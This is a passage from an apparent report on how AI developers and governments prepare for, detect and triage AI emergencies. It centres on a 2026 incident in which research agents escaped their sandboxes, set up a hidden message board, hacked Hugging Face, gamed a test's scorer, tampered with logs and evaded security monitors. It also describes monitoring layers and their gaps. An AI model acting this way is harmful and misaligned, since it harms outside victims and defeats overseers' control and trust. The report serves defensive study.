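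In the trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model counted in 32%, the highest share of any function. Coordination helps a little in nearly every crisis, whereas containment is needed less often but can decide the outcome. A planner who looked only at no-regret scores would therefore undervalue containment.

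Loss of control was the hardest class to improvise for. Some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 functions the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that all of them would work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. To raise that to 90%, each function would have to work more than 99% of the time. Partial preparation can therefore help very little when every function is essential.

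These results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of its 65 functions, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Mengesha and colleagues don't hold strongly to the ranking and present it mainly to show what the method can produce. The method also has deeper limits. It doesn't show planners when to act or whether a particular government has the functions it needs. It only partly avoids estimating likelihood, because the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the functions, so one that matters in eight similar cyberattacks gets counted eight times. The list also has to be redone as threats change, and the American scenarios were still shaping plans long after the threats had changed.

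### What a developer could keep ready

Mengesha and colleagues wrote about states. The judgements below extend their method to a single company, and are illustrative and untested.

A developer could start with the three kinds of event that its evaluation schedule misses: misuse incidents, control incidents and capability jumps. It could then vary each by whether the model is public or internal and whether the danger is ongoing or over, which gives 12 scenarios. In one, someone is using a jailbroken public model to attack a hospital. In another, an internal agent reached an outside network last night and has since stopped. Four capacities are needed in most of these scenarios.

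| Standing capacity | Misuse incident | Control incident | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call evaluators | Reproduce the attack and try it on other models | Work out what the agent did and what it could reach | Test for the ability that the surprise points to |
| Ready test sets | Known attacks and variations, to check a repair | Simulated systems with tempting ways out | Hard, unpublished tasks near each threshold |
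| Reserved compute | Run thousands of attempted jailbreaks | Replay the agent's task in isolation | Give the model many attempts and better tools |
| Tested stop mechanism | Suspend accounts or a feature | Halt the agents and cancel their passwords and keys | Freeze training or internal use |

Evaluators are the hardest of these to find at short notice. A company can move a software engineer to an urgent job in an afternoon, but it can't recruit an expert on pathogens that quickly, and an outside expert may need a contract and security checks before seeing anything. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest that companies could call on already vetted outside experts in an emergency. A rota would also deal with the Midas problem, if the people on it aren't already working on a scheduled evaluation.

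Test sets need upkeep because models improve until the questions are too easy, and published questions end up in training data. A developer therefore needs some tests that are too hard for its present models, or it will have nothing useful to run when a model improves sharply. Reserving compute is simpler, because ordinary research can use the reserve as long as someone has the authority to clear that research off the machines within an hour.

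The stop mechanism does the most to shorten the exposure window. If staff notice a problem after a week and stop the model within a day, the window is eight days, instead of about five weeks if they wait for a full assessment. The assessment still takes a month, but the model isn't running during that time.

Switching off a model is also the measure most likely to do harm, since customers may depend on the model, so staff will hesitate to do it. Even a switch that works perfectly offers no protection if the person on duty thinks that using it could end their career. To decide when a government would use a function, Mengesha and colleagues ask whether a government acting in good faith would both know that the moment had come and agree that it had. A developer could ask its engineers the same question about the switch.

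None of the four helps much once someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The thief can run the model on other machines, where the developer's stop mechanism has no effect. Standby capacity suits events that a developer can still interrupt, but developers have to do almost all the useful work against theft beforehand, through security.

Whether the reserve is worth its cost depends on how often surprises happen, and a developer that goes two years without one will be tempted to give the evaluators other work. Keeping the reserve small may be the best way to prevent this. Midas could afford to keep running experiments partly because it spent little on each one.

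### Emergency plans for governments

Some emergencies will be too large for the company that caused them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US federal government would cope with three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of a publicly released model to make biological weapons. For each, it covers how officials would find out, what they could do, and what is missing.

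Many of their ten recommendations are meant to help the government learn of emerging threats. They propose regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the leading developers, who are often the first to see a new ability. They also propose placing government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and setting up a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees have information the government needs but don't know whom to call.

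Wasil and colleagues also call for a dedicated preparedness unit and written plans with triggers that put them into effect. In the first 48 hours of the loss-of-control scenario, they would have the government halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring together experts on AI and national security. These are sensible first steps because all three are useful before anyone understands the problem. But officials would need to have the legal power to halt the work and know whom to summon, and neither is easy to arrange in 48 hours.

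Three detailed scenarios are easier to plan with than a grid of combinations, but they leave more gaps. Mengesha and colleagues make this criticism of Wasil's work and of a plan for loss of control that Boudreaux and colleagues published in October 2025 at RAND, an American research institute. Both cover their chosen threats in depth but omit others. The criticism is fair, but the two approaches complement each other. A government can learn from a broad survey that it needs some way to cut off computing power, but it also needs a detailed plan that specifies which data centre to call.

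China can fit AI into its existing general system for emergencies. Zhang and colleagues describe four phases in the country's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response, and recovery. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In guidelines issued that September, a national standards committee applied the four phases to companies offering generative AI, asking them to prepare, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards.

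Zhang and colleagues want China to go further and require developers to have safety frameworks, because its current rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security, with much less on catastrophe. They place the core of a framework, its thresholds and evaluations, in the first two of the four phases. The other two, response and recovery, need a separate plan, which a company with a good framework may not have.

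The Chinese system had a modest test in early 2026, when companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, faster than regulators expected. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. They could act quickly because bodies with the right authority already existed. However, restricting a program in offices the state controls is much easier than regaining control of one that is spreading by itself.

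Other countries have tended to build such connections too late. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments built their response networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance and checking which contacts with developers and allied regulators work. Both steps take few resources and were useful in most of their scenarios.

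### Drills

Drills can test whether any of this would work. On June 13, 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through their response to an invented emergency. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a cyber incident involving an AI system, working out how their organisations would cooperate and share information, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). This is good practice for coordination, but talking through a response can't show whether a shutdown command would work.

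Some developers have promised drills. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company to writing procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights and for severe jailbreaks, and to running exercises on them. The policy didn't specify how often. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises for China, based on past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember the procedures and the lessons from those events. Wasil and colleagues want the US government to hold regular drills and revise its plans based on what goes wrong.

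It is hard to show that drills improve the response to a real emergency. Serious emergencies are rare, and an organisation that rehearses carefully is probably well run in other ways, so a good response doesn't prove that the drills caused it. Wasil and colleagues point out that the federal government has used crisis exercises to test and improve its responses, which shows that officials value the exercises but not how well they work.

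A drill gives much better evidence on narrow questions than on judgement. A developer can measure how long it takes to cancel an agent's access, and check whether the on-call evaluator answers the phone and whether the reserved machines are free. Failures at these steps matter most when a response needs every part to work. Judgement is harder to test because participants know that nothing is at stake, so they are less likely to narrow their attention in the way that Staw and his co-authors describe. The scenario is also limited to events that its writer has imagined.

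Developers could make drills more surprising by having someone outside the response team write the scenario and having the organisers remove a key person or a monitoring tool halfway through. Past incidents provide realistic detail but prepare people for events that are already known, so it would be wise to take some scenarios from unfamiliar parts of a grid like the one Mengesha and colleagues used. A half-day drill every three months for 20 people takes only 40 working days a year, about a tenth of the time the same people would need for a single month-long evaluation.

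### Whether these findings apply to AI laboratories

A sceptical developer could object that little of this research is about AI. Computer firms in the 1990s were trying to ship products on time, and a mistake cost them sales. Nobody at Midas had to deal with a product that acted by itself. Emergency services seem more comparable, but a fire crew attends many fires, most of them alike, and learns quickly what works. An AI developer may face only a few serious control incidents, each different from the last, and the system involved may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

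The objection is strongest against the finding that regular intervals work better than reacting to events. Brown and Eisenhardt measured success at developing products, and a firm can do that well while ignoring many surprises. An AI developer that ignored surprises in the same way could cause a disaster. But the reason for Midas's trouble does apply to AI developers. An unplanned job took people away from a planned one, which can happen wherever two jobs need the same scarce staff, as they do in AI evaluation.

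Threat rigidity theory is meant to apply to people and organisations in general, which would include AI companies, but DeBode and colleagues' doubts about when it holds apply to them too. A developer shouldn't assume that its managers will freeze or stop listening, but it can easily guard against the possibility, for instance by deciding beforehand who must be heard before anyone restarts a model.

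Capability-based planning depends least on similarity between organisations, because each one writes its own scenarios. Its weakness is the lack of clear proof that it leads to better responses, even though governments have used it for years. The trial by Mengesha and colleagues does not provide that proof, because they rated imaginary crises. The main argument for the method is that the alternative, predicting the particular event, works badly for AI.

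A developer can run an unannounced drill on its own systems to settle these questions without relying on other people's research. It can time how long staff take to halt a test agent, then repeat the drill six months later. If staff take four hours when they expected to take ten minutes, that result applies to their laboratory regardless of what happened at Midas.

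## How an unexpected event is noticed

On-call evaluators and a tested stop mechanism help only after somebody notices that something is wrong. A developer may find out from the software and staff that monitor its models. A victim, a customer or an outside researcher may report the event. The developer may also search its old records after another company's accident and find that it had a similar one months earlier.

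The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's monitoring raised several alerts, Hugging Face published an account of the attack, and other developers made disclosures after the news broke. OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to recognise the problem before the break-in.

### Two months of signals

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no access to the internet or to other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left a note on a shared internal service on May 12, asking other agents for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had also got past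 their isolation and reached the internet.

Around that date, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled the next serious problem, in July, did not know the message board existed.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to break into software. They found that agents were using a shared service to post messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept it for another week.

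Late on July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and software that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the known gaps and told the service's supplier about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also cleared the message board, according to OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

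From July 11 to July 13, agents looking for answers to their test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was. The company had already reported the attack to the police, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

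OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in accounts connected with the shared service. This time responders began to stop the test, about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

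Staff still had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service while investigating. The two companies had been investigating the same event separately, and OpenAI announced its part in it on July 21.

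The exposure window was 40 days, counted from the first unintended internet access on May 26 to the repairs on July 5. The repairs kept the agents off the internet for about two days. OpenAI decided to stop the test eleven and a half days after the agents got back online.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the results. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

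The agents had read the published version of the test, which checks whether a model found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so all that work gained them nothing, and many could have stopped days earlier with the same score.

According to the reporters Metz and Stone, the agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies but seemed to put less effort into hiding from people. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. In their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, the models wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. OpenAI also found attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none had altered the logs available to its monitors. Anyone who had read the agents' reasoning in early July would probably have understood what was happening.

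Three researchers investigated the incident at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident, so they can report much less about May and June, when staff missed the early signals. They couldn't question the research model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had cut off access to it. There were far too many transcripts for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models for the analysis, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had played a smaller part in the attack. In one case, the analysing model described another agent's deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions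 they mark.

### Why no early signal started a review

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the summary it published the same day, the company wrote "should have." By June 27, two weeks before the break-in, responders had already identified the message board and the movement through the network, so the stronger wording is right for that date.

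The setting probably made that alert easy to dismiss. In ExploitGym, models are told to attack software, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so signs of hacking could easily be mistaken for part of the test. This is a guess, because OpenAI gives no reason for the decision to let the test continue, but the same confusion could arise in any test of dangerous abilities. The staff on duty would have done better to ask whether the agents were attacking anything other than their assigned target, which the responders already knew they were.

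In July, staff responded as they would to an ordinary security flaw. They fixed the flaw, warned the supplier and went back to work. That response is reasonable when the repair shuts out an outside intruder, but here the models that had found the flaw returned to the same kind of test a day after the repairs. The main research model had also been in training during the weeks when the first message board was active, and its agents soon found a way to build another.

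The outage was also evidence about the models' abilities. Agents had found and used a previously unknown flaw in commercial software, which is the sort of result a scheduled cybersecurity evaluation is designed to produce. An event-triggered review would have examined what else the models could find and whether the sandbox was strong enough for models with that ability, which repairing one service did not do.

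Different groups also knew different parts of the problem. The team in May knew about the message board and the internet access, and the responders in June knew about the message board and the movement through the network. The leaders in July knew that agents had taken over the service, but not that the agents were communicating through it. Nobody seems to have had the job of putting these observations together. OpenAI already used software to monitor the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the incident took place.

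Hindsight makes it easy to judge the staff unfairly. They must have seen plenty of odd behaviour that came to nothing, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts they dismissed correctly. An agent leaving a note about a missing file could easily have seemed like another harmless oddity. This is a fairly good defence of their response in May, but a much weaker one for June 27 and hardly one at all for July 5, when responders knew that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure.

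If a second breach of isolation within 90 days had automatically started a review, one would have begun on June 27 without anyone having to judge how serious the alert was. Such a rule would work only if staff recorded the first breach where the people handling the second could find it.

### Reports from outside

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. It didn't need to see OpenAI's logs or understand ExploitGym, and it was not inclined to dismiss the activity as part of a test. An outside report can therefore expose a problem that the developer's staff have overlooked or misread.

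A victim's report usually comes after the harm, and the victim may not know whom to tell. Hugging Face could say that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which company's model was behind the attack. At the time, OpenAI was running hacking tests on powerful models with reduced safeguards, and its agents had been using Hugging Face accounts since May. Yet OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 and asked whether OpenAI itself had been harmed. If it had also searched its network records for traffic to Hugging Face, it might have found the connection three days sooner, before the agents got into its stored secrets.

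After any public report of an attack by an unidentified AI agent, a developer whose models could have carried it out should check its own records first. The search takes little work compared with a full evaluation, and a negative result also helps the victim by ruling out one possible source. The search depends on the victim publishing enough detail, such as the dates and addresses involved, for the developer to know what to look for.

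### Searching old records

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. The breaches, some as early as April, happened during cybersecurity evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also reported that a model had hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

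About three months passed between the breach and the disclosure in the earliest of Anthropic's cases. An evaluation every three months would not necessarily have found the breach sooner, because it happened during an evaluation. A test score measures how well a model attacked its target, so someone has to check separately whether the target was a real company.

Searching old records works because the searcher now knows what to look for. Before July, it was not obvious that anyone should search millions of records for an agent breaking into an unrelated company to do better on a test. OpenAI also searched millions of its own past training and evaluation runs, and found that agents in one training run had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as frequent as before, but more of them involved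 serious breaches, such as sharing data, so a monitor that only counted messages would have missed the change.

A look-back mostly finds more incidents of the kind that prompted it. A search for agents that escape to the internet won't find a model that quietly gives worse answers to safety researchers. A look-back also depends on the company having kept the records and being willing to publish an embarrassing result. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches, but an outsider can't tell how many developers searched and found nothing, and how many never searched.

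According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A shared log would let staff at one developer search for another's accident within days, whereas now they depend on what that developer chooses to publish. Developers that signed the European *Code of Practice* already have some obligation to follow one another's accidents.

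### OpenAI's new monitoring and the replay

A developer's own monitoring is the only one of these routes that can catch an event before it harms anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the pre-release evaluations had not covered. They paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before restoring access.

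After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI greatly expanded this monitoring and described the result in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system, describes its four layers. First, classifiers that need little compute look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They pass suspicious cases to a second model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If that model also flags a case, an investigating agent reviews the first agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a last automated step compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

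The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That is expensive, but a company can plan for it, and the alternative may be a long interruption to its research.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reported. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Nobody outside the company has published a verification of the result.

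The replay shows that the old arrangement had a gap that money and effort could close. It is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect the next incident, mainly because OpenAI already knew what to look for. While investigating, the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the behaviour that had occurred in July, then tested them on that same behaviour. Even a large improvement on this test wouldn't show how well they would detect new behaviour.

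Even if the test had been fair, a single case would be too few. If the monitors catch a fraction p of serious incidents, they would pass a test on one randomly chosen incident with probability p, so a single pass rules out only values of p below 5% at the 95% confidence level. To rule out everything below 90%, OpenAI would need 29 passes in a row on unrelated incidents, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The 1,200 or so agents don't count as 1,200 independent tests, since they shared a message board and copied one another.

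The July agents may also have been unusually easy to catch because they wrote so openly about their plans. According to Diario TI, OpenAI thinks that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. A monitor that depends on candid reasoning could therefore do well on a recording from July but badly on a later model. To avoid making this worse, OpenAI doesn't lower a model's reward when a monitor flags a training run, because a model punished for revealing bad behaviour may learn to hide it.

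The replay tested software, but the response also depends on people. On June 27 a real alert reached responders, who understood what the agents were doing and let them continue. An earlier alert would have helped only if the staff on duty had reacted differently.

The September escape that led OpenAI to pause training is better evidence, because it was a live event. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had not tuned its monitors on that event, which also tested the human response. Still, it was another escape to the internet, the kind of event OpenAI was watching for most closely after July. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses the general problem of whether results on known failures carry over to unfamiliar ones, which it calls external validity.

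OpenAI has begun to gather more varied evidence from simulated attacks, invented transcripts and recorded incidents, though it hasn't published detection rates. METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat a version of the monitoring from before the expansion, and found that some activity it should have covered could go unreviewed. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the weaknesses. Outside testers who choose their own attacks provide a more demanding check than a replay, because the developer can't prepare for a case it hasn't seen.

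### The arithmetic of false alarms

The replay also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that raises an alert about everything will catch every incident, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alerts. Serious events are so rare that even with a very accurate monitor, most alarms will be false.

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common serious events are (r), how often the monitor catches them (d), and how often it flags harmless activity (f):

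**Share of alerts that are real = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)**

In an invented example, a developer's agents carry out one million runs in a week, of which ten are serious. A monitor catches 95% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will produce 9.5 true alerts on average and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

A second check could then look at each alert more closely. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about nine true alerts and ten false ones remain, so 47% of the remaining alerts are real.

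| Invented example, per week | First check only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Serious runs missed, out of ten | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Staff time at 20 minutes per alert | 336 hours | 6 hours |

The second check almost doubles the number of serious runs that the system misses. It is still worth using here, because people can't properly investigate 1,000 alerts a week when 99 in every 100 are false. They will begin to skim, and an alert with a plausible innocent explanation, like the one on June 27, will be among the first they dismiss. So although the single check flags more serious runs, people relying on it could easily catch fewer of them.

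These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one run in a million is serious, the share of alerts that are real after both checks falls from 47% to about 8%. The example also assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If both checks use similar models to read the same reasoning, a well-disguised attack could get past both, and the second would add less than the table shows. METR's analysing model, which played down a deceptive act, is a small example of how this could happen. OpenAI's last layer partly avoids the problem by consulting network records, which don't depend on how an agent describes its actions.

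OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that its first layer classifies as harmless to the second layer, to find out what the first misses. This works well for finding common blind spots, but it would seldom catch a rare event. In the invented example, the first layer misses one serious run every two weeks, so a 5% sample would include one of these runs about every 40 weeks.

### Staff to answer the alerts

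Reviewing the 1,000 weekly alerts from a single check, at 20 minutes each, would take more than eight full-time people. If a second check filtered those alerts, one person could review the week's remainder in a day. Using more computing power on filtering saves the time of specialists, who are much harder to find. But a developer can't just hire one person for one day a week, because nobody knows when the alerts will come.

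The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. A normal work schedule covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an alert at a random time has about a three in four chance of arriving when the office is closed. An alert that arrives on Friday evening could go unread for more than 60 hours, twice the warning that the new monitors gave in the replay.

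False alarms have already forced OpenAI to limit its alerts. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from most other activity go out during working hours, and the company has turned them off for internal use of its coding agents. This is understandable, since people who are woken every night for nothing will soon stop reacting. The 15-minute response in September therefore shows only how quickly OpenAI can respond where it has round-the-clock cover.

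Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. One person may not be enough. The responders in June and July understood network security, but someone also needed to recognise that the models' behaviour was the main problem. A developer that wants a security engineer and an alignment researcher on duty at all times needs at least nine people on the rota. With about 19 alerts a week, they would have plenty of time for other work, as long as they could drop it immediately.

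A smaller company may not be able to afford to have the right people on duty at all hours. It could instead run its riskiest tests only when those people are at work, which would slow its work but require no extra staff. OpenAI is developing software that automatically pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

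## Sorting events by severity and deciding who may act

In thirty minutes, responders can read part of a log but can rarely explain it. They have to decide how urgent an event is before they understand it, much as a triage nurse decides who sees a doctor first without making a diagnosis. In a safety team, triage means assigning each event to a severity tier, a class of events with its own deadline, decision-maker and default action.

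### What responders know in the first hour

A log usually records which account acted, its permissions and its actions, but not the reason for them. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argued in a sponsored article that investigators should therefore first ask whose credentials the agent used. The advice serves the company's commercial interest, but it is also consistent with the July attack, which Hugging Face could trace without knowing whose agent was behind it.

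More time doesn't always bring better evidence. An AI system may act differently under similar conditions, so staff may be unable to reproduce an incident afterwards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services.

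Responders can usually answer four questions, at least roughly, from the information they have. One is how much harm the event could do. Responders should judge this by what the agent or attacker can now do, which may be far worse than anything it has done so far. For example, in late June, OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a shared service and were using it partly to leave each other notes.

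Responders also need to know whether the event is still going on, because that determines how much time they have. A log that shows no new activity is weak evidence that the event is over. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after cybersecurity tests resumed.

Responders should also ask whether anyone can undo the harm. A developer can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't recall copied model weights. Finally, they should ask whether the event has spread beyond the developer, because the developer then can't stop it alone and may have to warn others.

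### When the answers are missing

Some of these answers will be missing, and responders must then decide whether to wait for them. Let p be the probability that an event is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile on average if:

**p > C/H**

If an incident would do 50 times as much harm as a pause, responders should pause whenever the probability of an incident is above 2%. In the invented monitoring example given earlier, 47% of the alerts that passed both checks were real, so those alerts easily justify a pause. Only 0.9% of alerts were real after the first check alone, so pausing for each of those would do more harm than it prevented. But if an incident would do 500 times as much harm as a pause, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and alerts would justify a pause after the first check alone.

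An event should therefore move up a tier when an important question about it is unanswered. If the answer so far is "We don't know whether it reached the internet," H could be very large, and a responder who goes by the most likely explanation will ignore that possibility.

If applied without limit, this rule would put nearly every event in the top tier, because so much is unknown at the start. A developer could let missing answers raise an event by at most one tier and have staff reassess the tier at a fixed time, when some of those answers should be available. Staff could then lower the tier without anyone having to admit to overreacting.

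It also helps to write the criteria beforehand, because a team that settles an incident's severity during the incident spends the first hour arguing about a label. In QCon San Francisco's *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?* (2026), Em Ruppe, an incident commander in the software industry, asked other engineers whether they settle severity during the incident.

### The federal practices of October 2026

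On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. Their document uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires it in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing test sandboxes.

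NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) counts an agent's significant uninstructed actions as a control incident if they breach explicit or implicit limits that its operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An event counts as a near miss if it presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

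The definition depends on what the agent did, so an event can be an incident even if it harms no one. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but this was very probably a control incident. If the agent had found a working password for an outside system and not used it, the event would have been closer to a near miss.

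The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Some events are both, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes a payment or moves machinery without permission.

The practices follow five stages. The later ones in this table draw on the National Law Review's summary.

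| Stage | Practices | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Minimal access, a strict list of permitted network destinations, severity scoring, drills, a channel for outside reports |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Securing the monitors | Watching the model, its software, the host machine and the network; placing decoys to catch escaped agents; attacking the monitors to test them |
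| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Tamper-resistant logs, saved model weights, automatic shutdown of affected runs, cancelled credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment checks before restarting | Rebuilding from verified copies, replaying the incident against the new controls, recording the risk that remains |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notices to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, legally required reports, voluntary sharing of incidents and near misses |

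Most of this is established cybersecurity practice, and the agencies present it that way. The newer parts concern the agent itself. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities," and should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on any software that reads it. Investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. If an incident happens during training, the developer should avoid repairs that reward the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

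An affected run should shut down automatically, and Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* notes that severity determines whether developers should also suspend similar agents. The Vanguard USA reports that developers should have shutdown policies for monitor failures as well as agent misbehaviour. Work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

All ten practices are voluntary. Developers must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but they can choose whether to share details of a near miss with NIST and the NSA. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages all organisations using AI to adopt the practices, and a National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable care. If courts and insurers agree, a developer could face legal or financial consequences for ignoring the practices even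 without a new law.

The main gap for triage is that the agencies ask developers to score severity but provide no scale, so two developers could follow the guidance and still put the same event in different tiers. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work.

The agencies' treatment of adversaries is also awkward. If someone hides a malicious instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. The distinction is useful afterwards because the two kinds of event need different fixes. But in the first hour, a responder who sees an agent sending files to an unknown address can't tell which kind it is and should stop it either way. The NSA's press release makes the distinction less clear by describing control incidents as actions with real-world impact outside the user's intent. A hidden instruction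 could easily cause such an action, while a message board inside OpenAI's network might not fit the description.

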